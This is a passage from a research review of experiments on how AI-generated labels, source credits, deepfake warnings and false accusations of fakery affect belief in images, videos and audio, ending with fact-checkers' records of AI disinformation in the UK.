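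People also rated the same posts with the same orderly records about 0.09 points higher when some neighbouring posts had incomplete or invalid records. The researchers tested four names for the icon, including "Content Credentials" and "Content History", and three layouts, but neither the wording nor the design made a detectable difference. By contrast, the author badges in *Virtual lab coats* did affect credibility once their meaning was explained, so explaining a mark may matter more than redesigning it.

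### Credit for a genuine photograph

News organisations have long printed the name of the agency and the photographer beneath a picture. The credit works as a modest verification mark because it implies that a person with a camera was there. In *AI Images, Labels and News Demand*, a University of Warwick working paper, Adena, Alabrese and colleagues (2025) tested whether it still reassures readers. They had 2,870 adults in Britain read a real article about protests in California from *The Conversation*, a news site written by academics. The article came with either its original agency photograph or a closely matched image from OpenAI's DALL·E, and with or without a line stating the picture's source. Participants then had to say whether the image was AI-generated.

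| Image | No source line | Source line |
|---|---|---|
| Genuine photograph | 47.2% thought it was AI | 42.9% thought it was AI |
| AI image | 45.8% thought it was AI | 51.6% thought it was AI |

Without source lines, people suspected the genuine photograph slightly more often than the fake, so they could not tell the two apart ($d'$ was about 0). The credit reduced suspicion of the genuine photograph by 4.3 points, about 0.09 SD, and with roughly 700 people per group, this difference could be due to chance. With the source lines, $d'$ rose to about 0.22, but almost half of the people who saw "AI-generated image" printed under the AI picture still answered that it wasn't AI-generated.

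Participants spent more than 90 seconds on the page on average, so inattention to the article doesn't explain this. They may have paid little attention to the line under the picture, and the credit, "EPA-EFE/Caroline Brehman", doesn't contain the word "photograph". The question also came after the article and allowed only yes or no, so people who hadn't thought about the picture had to guess, which moves every figure towards 50%. The experiment used a single picture of a type that DALL·E could imitate well. A credit might have more effect on a picture that people had some other reason to believe.

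Neither the AI image nor the source lines changed the share of people who requested the outlet's newsletter, which was between 36.5% and 39.3% in all four groups. People who believed the picture was AI-generated requested it about 10 percentage points less often than people who believed it was real, even when the picture was the genuine photograph. The researchers conclude that belief about the picture's origin matters more than its actual origin. However, the experiment randomized the pictures and source lines but not the beliefs. Participants chose whether to request the newsletter before answering the question about the picture, and some who already disliked the article may have been readier to call its picture fake.

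## Experiments with AI labels and accusations of fakery

The Warwick experiment identified its picture as AI-generated in a short line that was easy to overlook. Most experiments on AI labels use a more prominent notice, and participants usually believe the labelled item less.

### What a label does to the item that carries it

Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues (2025), in *Labeling AI-generated media online*, ran two experiments with 7,579 Americans in total. Each person saw one social media post containing an AI-generated image that journalists or fact-checkers had already found misleading. The post had either no label or one of several labels. After an unrelated distraction task, participants rated how much they believed the post's claim. Averaged across all the labels, labeling reduced belief by 0.21 SD in the first experiment and 0.25 SD in the second. The second experiment also asked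 about the image itself, and labeling reduced its credibility by 0.34 SD.

Those averages include labels such as "manipulated" and "false". In the first experiment, the plain "AI-generated" label lowered belief in the claim by 0.14 SD, slightly less than the BBC's name had added to a WhatsApp message. It had no detectable effect on how willing people were to share, like or comment on the post. Every post was misleading, so any fall in belief was an improvement, and the experiments can't show how the label would affect belief in a true claim.

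In the first study of *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated* (Altay and Gilardi, 2024), 1,976 Americans rated 16 headlines, half true and half false. Each story had a version written by people and a version written by ChatGPT, and participants saw one or the other. Labelling a headline as AI-generated lowered ratings whether it was true or false, and whether a person or ChatGPT had written it. When all the ChatGPT headlines were labelled and no others were, ratings of accuracy and willingness to share fell by 0.17 points on a six-point scale.

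In that study, people rated the ChatGPT versions 0.23 points more accurate than the originals when neither had a label, so the label removed roughly as much belief as ChatGPT's wording had added. Both effects were small next to the 1.32-point difference between true and false headlines. The comparison doesn't cover realism, though, because headlines don't imitate recordings.

In their second study, Altay and Gilardi tested why the label lowers belief by giving some participants an explanation of what "AI-generated" meant. The label no longer lowered belief among participants told that AI had only polished the text or written a first draft. When participants were told that AI had chosen the topic and written the whole article, the label lowered belief about as much as it did with no explanation. They conclude that people assume full automation unless told otherwise.

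Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2025), in *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content*, used a random sample of 3,861 British adults because people who volunteer for online studies may differ from the wider public. Participants read an article about universal basic income on a page designed to look like BBC News. For half of them, it ended with an "AI" icon and a notice that ChatGPT had generated the report. This label lowered the article's perceived accuracy by 0.16 points on a five-point scale. It also made people less interested in learning about the policy, but it didn't change their support for it or their general concern about misinformation. Contrary to the researchers' prediction, the label had less effect on people who had first read a short explanation of generative AI.

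A label can also change perceived authenticity without changing trust. In *From AI labels to trust*, Fu, Zhang and Zhang (2026) showed 617 young adults a five-minute AI-generated video about a time-management technique. A label that stayed on the screen throughout lowered perceived authenticity but had no detectable effect on trust in the video or willingness to share it. The size of the drop is unclear because the printed averages (4.92 and 4.21 out of 7) imply a drop more than twice as large as the regression does. Still, the pattern makes sense, because viewers who learn that a presenter is synthetic have no particular reason to doubt advice about taking breaks.

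### Saying how it was made, or saying that it misleads

Harm labels might be expected to reduce belief more than process labels, because they comment directly on the claim. The evidence is mixed.

Pawelczyk, Dimmery and Yan, in *Implied Authenticity Effect?*, tested both kinds of label on 877 Instagram users in Germany in April 2025. Participants saw 12 posts, mostly about politics. Six showed AI-generated or AI-altered images that had circulated online, and six showed genuine news photographs. For some participants, three of the six AI images were labeled "AI-generated", and for others, three were labeled "Misleading". Participants judged whether the event in the image had actually taken place, which is closer to claim belief than to perceived authenticity, the term the paper uses. The two labels reduced belief by almost exactly the same amount.

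| Study | Effect of an "AI-generated" label | Effect of a harm label |
|---|---|---|
| Wittenberg and colleagues, first experiment | −0.14 SD | −0.27 SD ("manipulated"), −0.23 SD ("false") |
| Wittenberg and colleagues, second experiment | −0.18 SD | −0.14 SD ("could mislead people") |
| Pawelczyk and colleagues | −0.27 SD | −0.28 SD ("misleading") |
| Altay and Gilardi | −2.66 percentage points | −9.33 percentage points ("false") |

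Pawelczyk and colleagues suggest that people treat any label as a general sign to be careful and don't process its exact meaning. However, the small print under their "Misleading" label also said that AI had generated the image, so both groups received the same information about its origin. Adding a warning to that information made little difference, but the experiment didn't test the warning alone.

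Based on the table, the wording of the warning seems to matter more than its category. "False" answers the question participants in Altay and Gilardi's study had to answer, and it had 3.5 times the effect of "AI-generated". The vaguer labels "Misleading" and "could mislead people" did no better than the plain statement of origin.

In their second experiment, Wittenberg and colleagues varied the two kinds of information separately. Saying that AI had generated the image reduced the image's credibility by 0.23 SD, about twice as much as saying that it could mislead people (0.11 SD). The effects on belief in the claim were closer (0.18 and 0.14 SD). A label with both statements reduced belief by 0.34 SD, with no sign that either statement strengthened the other. Saying that AI generated an image seems to work mainly by making people doubt the image, and some of that doubt then extends to the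 claim.

### What labels do to everything else

Pawelczyk and colleagues also ran what they describe as the first systematic test of the implied authenticity effect for images. People who saw some labelled images believed the unlabelled ones more, by 0.057 SD (95% interval 0.014 to 0.100), about a fifth the size of the effect on labelled images.

Whether this is harmful depends on which unlabelled images people believed more. On a scale from 0 to 1, belief in the genuine photographs rose by 0.024, and belief in the unlabelled AI images rose by 0.011, an increase that chance could easily produce. The study was too small to establish that the two increases differ. If the estimates are accurate, though, labels improved discernment, because people believed genuine photographs slightly more and labelled AI images much less.

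Suppose that a platform labels a share $s$ of its AI-made fakes. Using these estimates, the average change in belief in a fake is

$$-0.091\,s + 0.011\,(1 - s)$$

Average belief in fakes would fall if the platform labelled more than about 11% of them. *Unspectacular Feed* cites an audit of Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube by Rijsbosch and colleagues, in which only 33% of the deepfakes that experts identified carried a platform's label. At that rate, average belief in fakes would fall by about 0.023. The calculation assumes that the increase in belief for unlabelled images stays the same whatever share of fakes has labels, which these experiments didn't test. People might trust unlabelled images more on a platform with a reputation for labelling thoroughly.

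*That's another doom I haven't thought about* (Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues, 2025), the study of AI labels and true claims that *Unspectacular Feed* summarises, reports results less favourable to labels. Pawelczyk's genuine photographs all showed real events, so believing them more was an improvement. Höltervennhoff and colleagues also included genuine photographs with false claims, a common kind of misinformation that an AI label can't flag. They showed 24 posts to each of 1,354 people in the United States and the European Union. The posts were split equally among the four combinations of AI or human-made images with true or false claims. A third of the participants saw no labels, a third saw a correct label on every AI image, and a third saw labels with some errors.

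| Post | How labels changed belief in the claim |
|---|---|
| AI image, false claim | Fell |
| AI image, true claim | Fell |
| Human-made image, false claim | Rose |
| Human-made image, true claim | No detectable change |

Labels had a small intended effect, with people correctly rejecting 84.9% of false claims with labelled AI images, compared with 82.1% without the label. But labels also led to two kinds of mistake, and overall sensitivity ($d'$) for telling true claims from false ones fell from 0.47 to 0.41, a drop that was barely statistically significant. The criterion didn't change, so labels hadn't made people more suspicious in general. Participants seem to have treated a label as a sign that the claim was false, and its absence as a sign that the claim was true.

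Relying on labels in this way couldn't have helped them, because half of the claims were true whether the image was AI-generated or human-made. To get enough true claims with AI images, the researchers had to rewrite the captions of false posts. If most realistic AI images attached to news claims in an actual feed are deceptive, a label does carry some information about the claim, and relying on it is more reasonable. People who did so could still be fooled by old photographs with new captions.

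Höltervennhoff and colleagues say there was no such effect on unlabelled headlines in Altay and Gilardi's study, and think text and pictures may differ in this way. The two image experiments also had one conflicting result, as labels increased belief in genuine photographs of real events in Germany but not in true claims with human-made images in the larger study. An effect of 0.057 SD is small enough that some experiments will miss it.

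About 76% of participants who saw the labels still wanted them on real platforms, but many did not trust them to be complete. In the group with correct labels, 67% said they had noticed unlabelled AI images, although there weren't any. The question was somewhat leading, but the answers suggest that a missing label doesn't reassure people enough to produce a large implied authenticity effect.

### What remains after a warning

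A claim can still be true when the illustration accompanying it is labeled "AI-made." But a video of a man confessing is no evidence against him if he never said the words, and people who accept that the video is fake should ignore it.

Clark and Lewandowsky found that a deepfake still influences many people who have been warned about it. Their first experiment compared 75 people who watched a deepfake of John Carter, after reading that somebody had flagged it as a deepfake, with 100 people who watched a control version in which slot-machine noise covered the incriminating words. On a scale from −3 to +3, the warned group rated Carter's guilt at 0.87 on average, and the control group rated it at −0.40. The 52 people in the warned group who said afterwards that they thought the video was a deepfake also gave an average rating of 0.87, and just over half of those 52 gave the content of the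 video as a reason for thinking Carter guilty.

The second experiment also showed the fake to some people without a warning, so the warning's effect can be measured. Guilt averaged 2.14 without the warning, 0.62 with it and −0.29 in the control group. The deepfake therefore added 2.43 points without the warning and 0.91 with it, so a little more than a third of its influence remained. Spearing and colleagues also found, in samples several times larger, that a specific warning reduced a deepfake's influence but did not remove it.

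These warnings came before the video, when they should work better according to the reasoning behind the sleeper effect. In the experiment Petrova describes with deepfakes of American and Dutch politicians, fact-checks also failed to repair all the damage to reputations.

Clark and Lewandowsky acknowledge another explanation for their result. Participants judged the guilt of a fictional character, Carter, in a story that contained an invented fake. They might reasonably have thought that the experimenters wouldn't have written a confession into the story if Carter were innocent. Viewers outside an experiment don't have this reason to believe a fake. The average of 0.87 is also close to "maybe yes" rather than a confident verdict. The experiments give good evidence that a warning doesn't fully undo a fake's influence, but the remaining influence could be larger or smaller outside the laboratory.

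Other people read only a general warning, "Please be aware of the existence of deepfake videos". This didn't make them any more likely to think the video was fake, but their average guilt rating for the fake fell to 0.73, almost as low as with the specific warning. The general warning also lowered guilt ratings among people who watched the genuine recording, from 2.18 to 1.49. The researchers advise against general warnings because they weaken good evidence too.

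### Genuine footage called fake

Clark and Lewandowsky also put the specific warning on genuine recordings, falsely labelling them as fake. Their third experiment repeated the test with a new story, in which a vegan influencer called Amelia Palmer confesses to eating meat, and a deepfake that AI generated from scratch. The table shows the share of people who thought the person was guilty and cited the video as a reason.

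| Video | No warning | "Flagged as a deepfake" | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carter, deepfake | 86.5% | 47.1% | 39 points |
| Carter, genuine recording | 89.7% | 65.8% | 24 points |
| Palmer, deepfake | 87.5% | 56.0% | 32 points |
| Palmer, genuine recording | 83.3% | 78.9% | 4 points |

The accusation worked on genuine footage, but less well than on fakes. Across the two experiments combined, the warning's effect was about 23 percentage points larger for the fakes than for the genuine recordings. The 95% interval, also calculated from the published percentages, is roughly 6 to 39 points, and each group had only 34 to 60 people. The results for guilt ratings are less clear. The false accusation lowered Carter's average from 2.18 to 1.29 and Palmer's from 2.00 to 1.56, a drop that could be due to chance. The test in the Carter experiment did not detect a difference between the warning's effects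 on the fake and on the genuine recording.

Participants' explanations suggest why a true accusation of fakery might work better than a false one. Among people who accepted that a flagged deepfake was fake, 71% in the Carter experiment and 80% in the Palmer experiment pointed to something in the video itself, such as a visual defect. Fewer than half mentioned the warning. The warning seems to have prompted people to look for flaws, which the deepfakes had. If so, its effect depended on how realistic the video was, and a warning would reduce belief in a deepfake without visible flaws about as little as it does for a genuine recording.

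*EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* reports a similar reassessment in the brain activity of 30 people. Photographs and AI-generated faces produced the same electrical responses. Faces labeled with the wrong origin produced a larger P3 than unlabeled faces. Researchers associate this signal with re-evaluating what one has seen. The sample was small, and the signal doesn't indicate what the viewers concluded.

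People caught on video usually make the accusation of fakery themselves, and they have an obvious motive to lie. Grohmann and colleagues say that only one earlier series of experiments, by Schiff, Schiff and Bueno (2025), had tested whether such accusations work. Participants read about or watched one of four former politicians making an embarrassing statement, then read the politician's supposed response. With text, politicians who blamed misinformation gained more support than those who apologised or said nothing, whether they stressed how much false information was circulating or accused opponents of a smear. With video, stressing false information brought no gain over silence, and there were only some signs that accusing opponents did.

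Grohmann, Halle and Appel, in *Deepfake! A Liar's Dividend for Audiovisual Material*, suspected that the video result was misleading, partly because half of those videos were already somewhat familiar to participants. They showed 182 people, mostly German students, a genuine clip of one of two American state politicians slurring their speech. They asked participants to imagine finding the clip on social media with a claim that the politician was drunk. Participants then read either an apology or a statement that the video was a deepfake.

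| Rating, 1 to 7 | After an apology | After a false deepfake claim |
|---|---|---|
| Leadership ability, first politician | 2.97 | 4.39 |
| Leadership ability, second politician | 3.01 | 4.07 |
| Belief that the video was manipulated, first politician | 4.09 | 5.21 |
| Belief that the video was manipulated, second politician | 3.32 | 4.12 |

Because of the lie, leadership ratings rose by about 1.0 SD and belief that the clip was manipulated rose by about 0.7 SD. The lie had no detectable effect on trust in the media.

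Most of the benefit probably didn't come from convincing people that the clip was fake. The researchers estimated that this belief accounted for 0.20 of the 1.22 points that the lie added to leadership ratings, or about a sixth. The rest may have come from comparing the lie with an apology. A politician who apologises confirms the allegation, so the gap combines any gain from lying with the harm from confessing. The experiment had no group that read no response, so it can't separate the two. It also doesn't contradict the earlier null result for video, which compared a denial with silence rather than an apology.

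The clips may have made the lie easier to believe. Slurred speech is easy to fake by slowing a video down, and the audience didn't know the politicians. Even after an apology, people who saw the first politician's clip were undecided on average about whether somebody had manipulated it. A clear recording of a well-known person admitting to a bribe would presumably be harder to deny.

### Accusing and vouching

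False accusations against genuine footage have so far produced larger effects than attaching trusted names to fakes. Calling Carter's genuine confession a deepfake lowered belief in his guilt by roughly 0.6 to 0.7 SD, based on the spread of answers in that experiment, and the politicians' denials raised doubt about their clips by a similar amount. The effect for Palmer was smaller, at 0.29 SD, with a 95% interval from slightly below zero to 0.65. Attaching the names of the BBC and other real news outlets to fakes raised belief by less than 0.2 SD.

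The comparison is uneven because the accusations were explicit statements about a particular file, and the experimenters made sure that people read them, while a logo on a text message only implies that somebody checked it. Introducing the hit-and-run witness as a doctor or a fraudster had about as much effect as an accusation, but it described the speaker, not the recording.

When people already accept a recording, a frame has much more room to lower belief than to raise it. People who saw Carter's deepfake without any warning rated his guilt at 2.14, almost the same as those who saw the genuine recording. The scale ends at 3, so a "verified" badge on the deepfake could have raised that rating by at most 0.86 points, while an accusation of fakery could have lowered it by 2.43 before it reached the control group's level. A vouching frame would have more room to raise belief in a cruder fake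 that most viewers doubted, but none of these experiments tested that.

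## Experiments that vary context and realism together

A caption that presents a fake as authentic might make even a crude one believable, or it might work only on polished fakes. The studies that come closest to testing this vary both the context and the recording, but they differ in what they count as context, how they change the recording and what they ask participants afterwards.

### Followers and picture quality

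Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the perceived credibility of deepfakes*, tested the effects of context and of the video itself in separate experiments, with 518 people in total. Each experiment varied three features at two levels, giving eight versions of a video (a 2 × 2 × 2 design). One changed what a platform displays around a deepfake (the account's follower count, the video's popularity and its description). The other changed the video's definition (how sharp the picture is), length and editing.

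Both context and realism affected belief. People found a deepfake more credible when the account had more followers and when the video was more popular. The abstract mentions no effect of the description. High-definition deepfakes also deceived people more, even though a blurry picture can hide flaws. The effect of editing depended on length, since viewers had trouble spotting traces of it in videos longer than 30 seconds.

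A follower count is a weak provenance frame because it describes the account, not the file's origin. Shen and colleagues earlier found that popularity had no effect on belief in forged photographs, even between posts with 64,540 favourites and posts with 5. The two results may differ because Shen's participants rushed, or because video and photographs affect belief differently.

Jin and colleagues never combined a follower count with a level of picture quality, so their experiments can't show whether a popular account makes up for a fake's poor picture quality. The experiments were also fairly small. If the participants split evenly and each judged one video, about 130 people saw each version of each feature. A comparison this size will usually detect a difference of 0.35 SD but miss one of 0.18 SD, which was the effect of adding the BBC's name to a WhatsApp message.

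### One false message in three kinds of video

Weikmann, Egelhofer and Lecheler (2025), in *Beyond Credibility*, kept a false message constant and changed how the video supported it. In spring 2023 they showed 802 Austrians a Facebook post with a short clip of European Commission president Ursula von der Leyen. The clip came from a 2021 Vatican News interview about the importance of Christian values in Europe.

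One group saw the genuine clip with an accurate caption. The other three groups saw a caption claiming that von der Leyen "openly admits" that only Christian refugees from Ukraine are welcome. One of these groups saw that caption with the genuine clip, which put the clip in a false context. Another saw a crude edit, in which the researchers had inserted von der Leyen's own words about Christian refugees from other interviews. The third saw a deepfake, in which a voice imitator spoke a new sentence and a phone app matched the lips to it.

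Participants rated the post's credibility, how far they agreed that von der Leyen wants to give preference to Christian refugees, and her integrity, each from 1 to 7.

| Video | Caption | Credibility | Belief in the false claim | Integrity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine | Accurate | 3.78 | 3.47 | 4.06 |
| Genuine | False | 3.36 | 3.87 | 3.85 |
| Crude edit | False | 3.28 | 4.25 | 3.75 |
| Deepfake | False | 2.73 | 4.01 | 3.54 |

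(The paper prints 2.37 for the deepfake's credibility, but its confidence intervals and overall average both imply 2.73, so two digits have probably changed places.)

The deepfake was the least credible version, but people who saw it believed the false claim more than those who saw the genuine post, by 0.54 points. The gap was 0.78 points for the crude edit. A further analysis found no sign that credibility explained the effect on belief. Credibility ratings alone would have made the deepfake seem the least dangerous version, although it damaged von der Leyen's reputation the most.

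The design also allows a rough comparison of the effects of the caption and the footage. Two groups saw the same genuine clip under different captions, and the false caption raised belief in the claim by 0.40 points. Three groups saw the same false caption with different footage. Compared with the genuine clip, the deepfake raised belief by 0.14 points and the crude edit by 0.38. The caption's effect was therefore at least as large as that of the fabricated footage, which mildly supports the hypothesis. But after correction for multiple comparisons, each difference is uncertain by about half a point in either direction, and none is statistically significant on its own.

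The caption also states the false claim outright, as well as misdescribing the clip, so some of its effect may come from the claim and not from the provenance frame. No group saw a fabricated video with an accurate caption or with no caption, so the experiment can't show whether the caption would work better on a good fake than on a bad one.

Many people seem to have missed the caption. The researchers asked how far the post had included the statement that von der Leyen welcomes only Christian refugees from Ukraine. The average answer was 3.60 out of 7 among people who saw the genuine clip with a false caption saying exactly that, and 4.22 among those who saw the deepfake. Fabricated footage may therefore increase belief partly by making the message harder to miss, whether or not viewers take the footage as proof.

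The average belief score among people who saw the deepfake was 4.01, about the midpoint of the scale, so the typical viewer was undecided. The question about von der Leyen's views resembled the earlier question about what the post had said, so some people may have reported the post's message instead of their own opinion. To reduce this risk, the researchers placed the question among three other statements about the EU, and the videos didn't change belief in any of those.

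The more technically sophisticated videos weren't always more realistic. The crude edit used von der Leyen's real voice, while the deepfake used an imitator's. Weikmann and colleagues think the imitation may have made the deepfake less credible, and that a better one might have been more credible and perhaps spread the false belief further. They cite two studies, including one by Jin and colleagues, in which high-quality deepfakes were no less credible than genuine videos.

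### A "verified" label on synthetic speech

Erscoi and Kinnunen varied both the provenance label and the type of recording. Their 47 listeners, all native English speakers in the United States, acted as moderators for a fictional social media platform. Each heard 20 clips (940 trials in total): five of genuine speech, five wholly synthetic, and ten of genuine speech with synthetic parts spliced in. In a random half of the trials, the clip came with the text "This originates from a verified source", whether or not it was genuine. Listeners marked any stretch that sounded artificial. The researchers then divided each clip into 0.2-second windows and counted how many the listener had classified correctly.

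Listeners were right about 96.4% of the windows in genuine clips and 8.3% in wholly synthetic clips, a gap of $d = -4.04$. The label had no reliable main effect. Listeners marked about 3 percentage points more of the synthetic speech when the label was absent ($d = 0.11$, $p = 0.26$). At face value, the effect of recording type was more than thirty times as large as the effect of the label, which would be strong evidence against the hypothesis.

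The two figures measure different things, however, and the larger one comes mostly from how the researchers scored the task and how little people marked. A listener who heard no difference between the clips and marked 5% of each at random would be right about 95% of the genuine speech and 5% of the synthetic speech. The actual listeners marked 3.6% of the genuine speech and 8.3% of the wholly synthetic speech. That gap is 4.7 percentage points, or about 0.2 SD if the spread is the same as in the accuracy scores.

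A fairer comparison uses one outcome for both factors. When synthetic speech was spliced into real speech, listeners marked 29.3% of it, far more than in wholly synthetic clips, perhaps because they could compare it with the real voice. The difference was $d = -0.67$, about six times the label's effect of 0.11. But this compares two ways of using synthetic speech, not a better and a worse voice clone. The estimate of the label's effect is also imprecise, with a 95% interval, calculated from the published standard error, of about −0.04 to 0.26. The label may therefore have had no effect, or one slightly larger than the BBC's name had on text messages.

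Listeners also rated each clip on qualities such as how mechanical or expressive the voice sounded. The recording affected these ratings far more than the label did, with $d = -1.53$ between wholly synthetic and genuine speech, compared with about 0.05 for the label. So the label didn't make synthetic voices sound more natural. This is a real null result, but these ratings measure realism, and the hypothesis concerns belief.

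The task probably weakened the label too. Listeners knew they were looking for artificial speech, and Erscoi and Kinnunen acknowledge that this suspicion may have reduced the effect of their cues. Because the label was unrelated to the truth, an attentive listener might also have learned over 20 clips to ignore it. Listeners did respond to the label in other ways, finishing labelled trials about 32 seconds faster and changing their minds about a mark more often. Nobody asked them whether they believed what the speaker was saying, so their task was more like that of a moderator searching for splices than that of someone hearing the minister's clip on a broadcaster's page.

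### Real and AI-made pictures in suspicious posts

In *The Impact of Contextual Information in Social Media Posts*, a master's thesis from the University of Turku, Heikkilä (2026) varied the context of both authentic and AI-made images. For a course assignment, 73 cybersecurity students judged whether each of 20 images was authentic or a deepfake. They saw each image alone, then inside a mock social media post with a description and comments, then in the same post with a label stating the poster's intent. Some posts looked trustworthy and others suspicious, and each kind included both authentic and AI-made images.

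Students' accuracy fell from 65.1% when they saw the image alone to 60.8% when they saw it within a post. Adding the label made no further difference. Suspicious posts helped students recognise AI-made images but also led them to reject authentic ones, which means they became readier to answer "deepfake" in general. Trustworthy posts had no significant effect on either kind of image. Context also made students more confident, but the confident students were no more accurate.

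The result agrees with the experiments on accusations of fakery, in which casting doubt on a recording had more effect than vouching for one. But the students had already answered before they saw any context, so vouching for an image they thought authentic gave them no reason to change their answer. They also had longer to inspect an image when they saw it a second and third time, and Heikkilä used the same order for everyone, so the design can't separate the effect of context from the effect of longer inspection.

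Accuracy varied far more between individual images than between contexts. Students were right about one AI-made image 95% of the time and about another only 31% of the time. The first appeared in a suspicious post and the second in a trustworthy one, so context may explain a little of that gap. Most students said they used image quality, visual flaws and the post's description as clues, as expected of security students who know they are taking a detection test.

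Comparing authentic pictures with AI-made ones shows that a picture's appearance can matter a great deal in a test of this kind, though this is not the same as comparing realistic pictures with unrealistic ones. When appearance and context vary less, both effects can be small. McDermott, Mortensen and Wertz (2024), in *Measuring the Effect of Presentational Context and Image Authorship*, showed people newsworthy pictures by staff photographers or amateurs, on a news site or social media, and found only a small difference in credibility. If amateur photographs look less polished, the study roughly tests quality and context together, though it included no fakes.

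### Why the effect sizes can't be ranked

Two of these experiments report effect sizes for both context and realism, though the sizes may not be directly comparable. The figures below are absolute values in standard deviations.

| Study | Outcome | Effect of context | Effect of recording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weikmann and colleagues | Belief in the false claim | 0.23 (false caption) | 0.07 (deepfake), 0.20 (crude edit) |
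| Weikmann and colleagues | Credibility | 0.26 (false caption) | 0.39 (deepfake), 0.05 (crude edit) |
| Erscoi and Kinnunen | Share of synthetic speech marked | 0.11 ("verified" label) | 0.67 (wholly synthetic or spliced) |
| Erscoi and Kinnunen | Rated quality of the voice | 0.05 ("verified" label) | 1.53 (wholly synthetic or genuine) |

The caption affects belief in the false claim more than the recording does, while the recording has more effect on judgments of the voice. We can't conclude much about framing and realism in general from either result, because the effect sizes depend on which cues and recordings the researchers chose, as they did with the invented voice clones.

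The choice can even reverse the ranking, as another invented example with the minister's clip shows. Belief is again rated from 1 to 7, with an SD of 1.5.

| Clip | No caption | "Leaked audio" |
|---|---|---|
| Crude fake | 2.7 | 3.5 |
| Good fake | 4.4 | 5.2 |
| Genuine recording | 4.7 | 5.5 |

One team compares the genuine recording with the good fake. Using the recording instead of the fake changes belief by 0.3 points (0.20 SD), and the caption changes it by 0.8 points (0.53 SD), so the team reports that framing matters more than twice as much as realism. Another team uses the crude fake. The recording now changes belief by 2.0 points (1.33 SD) while the caption still changes it by 0.8, so this team reports that realism matters more than twice as much as framing. Both teams measured correctly, and their listeners respond to clips in the same way. The first team could also reverse its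 ranking by keeping the good fake and replacing the caption with a small grey link that few people notice.

The same thing happens in real data. Shen and colleagues analysed their forged photographs in two sets, one of Facebook mock-ups and one of Twitter mock-ups. The three pictures in the Facebook set had average credibility ratings from 3.08 to 4.06, and the choice of picture had a partial eta squared of about 0.06. The Twitter set included both the least and the most believed pictures, the cat-headed mouse and the bridge collapse, and its partial eta squared was about 0.56. They used the same rating scale and similar sources for both sets, so most of the ninefold difference comes from which pictures each set contained.

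Researchers often choose their fakes for good reasons unrelated to comparing context with realism. In *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation*, the researchers kept 82 AI-generated faces that raters had found clearly artificial, about a quarter of the original pool. That made sense for a study of labels, because ambiguous faces would have confused the results. But an experiment on realism would find a larger effect with those faces than with the discarded ones.

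One way round the problem is to ask how much extra quality a caption is worth. Suppose that the threshold model holds, with belief rising by $k$ points per step of quality below the threshold, and that a caption adds $f$ points. The caption then does as much as an improvement in quality of

$$\Delta q = \frac{f}{k}$$

If the caption adds 0.8 points and each step of quality adds 0.5, the caption has the same effect as 1.6 steps of quality. This ratio doesn't depend on which two fakes the researchers picked, as long as both have noticeable flaws. Above the threshold where flaws stop being noticeable, no improvement in quality can match the caption. On this model, whether the caption or quality matters more depends on how good the fake is, and a study that compares only two fakes measures that relationship at only one point.

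A conjoint experiment could measure several such trade-offs at once. Each participant judges a series of invented items whose features all vary at random, and the researchers estimate how much each feature contributes to the judgements. For synthetic media, the obvious design would vary the claimed source and the visual quality of the same fake, but nobody appears to have published one. *Exploring the Impact of Sentiment, Partisan Bias, and Likes on Truth Judgements*, a study from the London School of Economics, applies the method to misinformation, but the features in its title don't include a source or any measure of visual quality. The results of a conjoint experiment would still depend on the levels the researchers chose for each feature, so a ranking of features would be of little use unless the fakes covered the range of quality that people meet outside the laboratory.

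### Which version of the claim survives

These experiments don't directly support the unconditional claim that provenance frames change belief in synthetic media more than realism does. Jin and colleagues found effects of both provenance and realism but never combined the two. In the best-controlled test, the recording mattered more than the label when people were searching for fakes, but the test was small and didn't measure belief in a claim. Realism may well matter most in that situation, since suspicious audiences notice more flaws.

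The data do support the narrower claim that, after an ordinary encounter with a post, a change in context can move belief in a false claim by about as much as the differences in fabrication tested so far, provided that people notice the context. The evidence is one Austrian experiment with wide margins of error, together with the studies in which adding a warning to an unchanged deepfake, or changing its witness description, moved belief by half an SD or more. This evidence supports the comparison only for those particular fakes, and doesn't show whether a trusted name would increase belief more in a crude fake or a polished one.

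## Records of fakes in circulation

Fact-checkers' records show which fakes forgers make and what stories they attach to them, whereas in an experiment researchers choose both. Some records also show how far a fake spread. The records would support the hypothesis if they contained crude fakes that spread widely because of a convincing claim about their origin.

### Full Fact's 112 cases

Cunliffe-Jones, O'Leary and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Generated Disinformation in the UK*, studied 112 fact checks that Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, published between January 2025 and March 2026. They searched its website for words such as "AI" and "artificial", added cases from its internal records and removed false matches by hand. Confirmed or suspected AI material made up 24% of everything Full Fact checked in that period, up from 8% a year earlier. Full Fact's *What's the harm?* (2026),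 published in October, still puts the share at nearly a quarter. Full Fact's *Five lessons from our fact checking in 2025* (2025) counts four suspected AI cases in November 2024 and at least 27 in October 2025.

Many of these are only suspected cases of AI use. Full Fact said AI was involved in 33 of the 112 and almost certainly involved in another 13. In the other 66 it used weaker wording or didn't assess the likelihood. If the 112 cases are the ones behind the 24% figure, the 46 definite or almost certain cases make up about 10% of Full Fact's output.

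The team then assessed each case's potential for harm in stages. A case passed only if the claim would leave people with a substantially false understanding and acting on it could have serious consequences, such as unrest, fraud or illness. Enough people also had to believe the claim to bring those consequences about, and they had to have the means and motive to act. Finally, earlier research had to show that similar claims had contributed to similar harm.

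| Verdict | Cases |
|---|---|
| Potential to cause or contribute to a specific harm | 46 |
| Little or none: only narrowly inaccurate | 17 |
| Little or none: acting on the claim would not matter much | 19 |
| Little or none: too few people believed it | 24 |
| Little or none: believers lacked the means or motive to act | 6 |

The 46 cases could have caused harm, but the study did not test whether any of them did. One was an image of masked men with axes in a Birmingham hospital, which could have increased anger at migrants. Another was a video in which a deepfaked health expert promoted menopause supplements.

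Of the 66 cases judged to have little or no potential for harm, 42 were judged that way because of their context, regardless of how good the fake was. An AI-made picture showed Nicolás Maduro in American custody, but he really was in custody, so people who believed it were not much misled. Many people believed an AI video of Hurricane Melissa, but most of them lived nowhere near the hurricane's path. A fake showed the Burj Khalifa on fire, but people in Dubai could see that it was not.

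But context here is broad, and includes what was true at the time and where the audience lived. Cunliffe-Jones and colleagues list factors such as the size of the audience, how credible it found the claim, and whether the claim fitted a wider false narrative. They don't list whether a post called its file "leaked" or put it under a news logo, so the classification can't show which provenance frames did the most harm.

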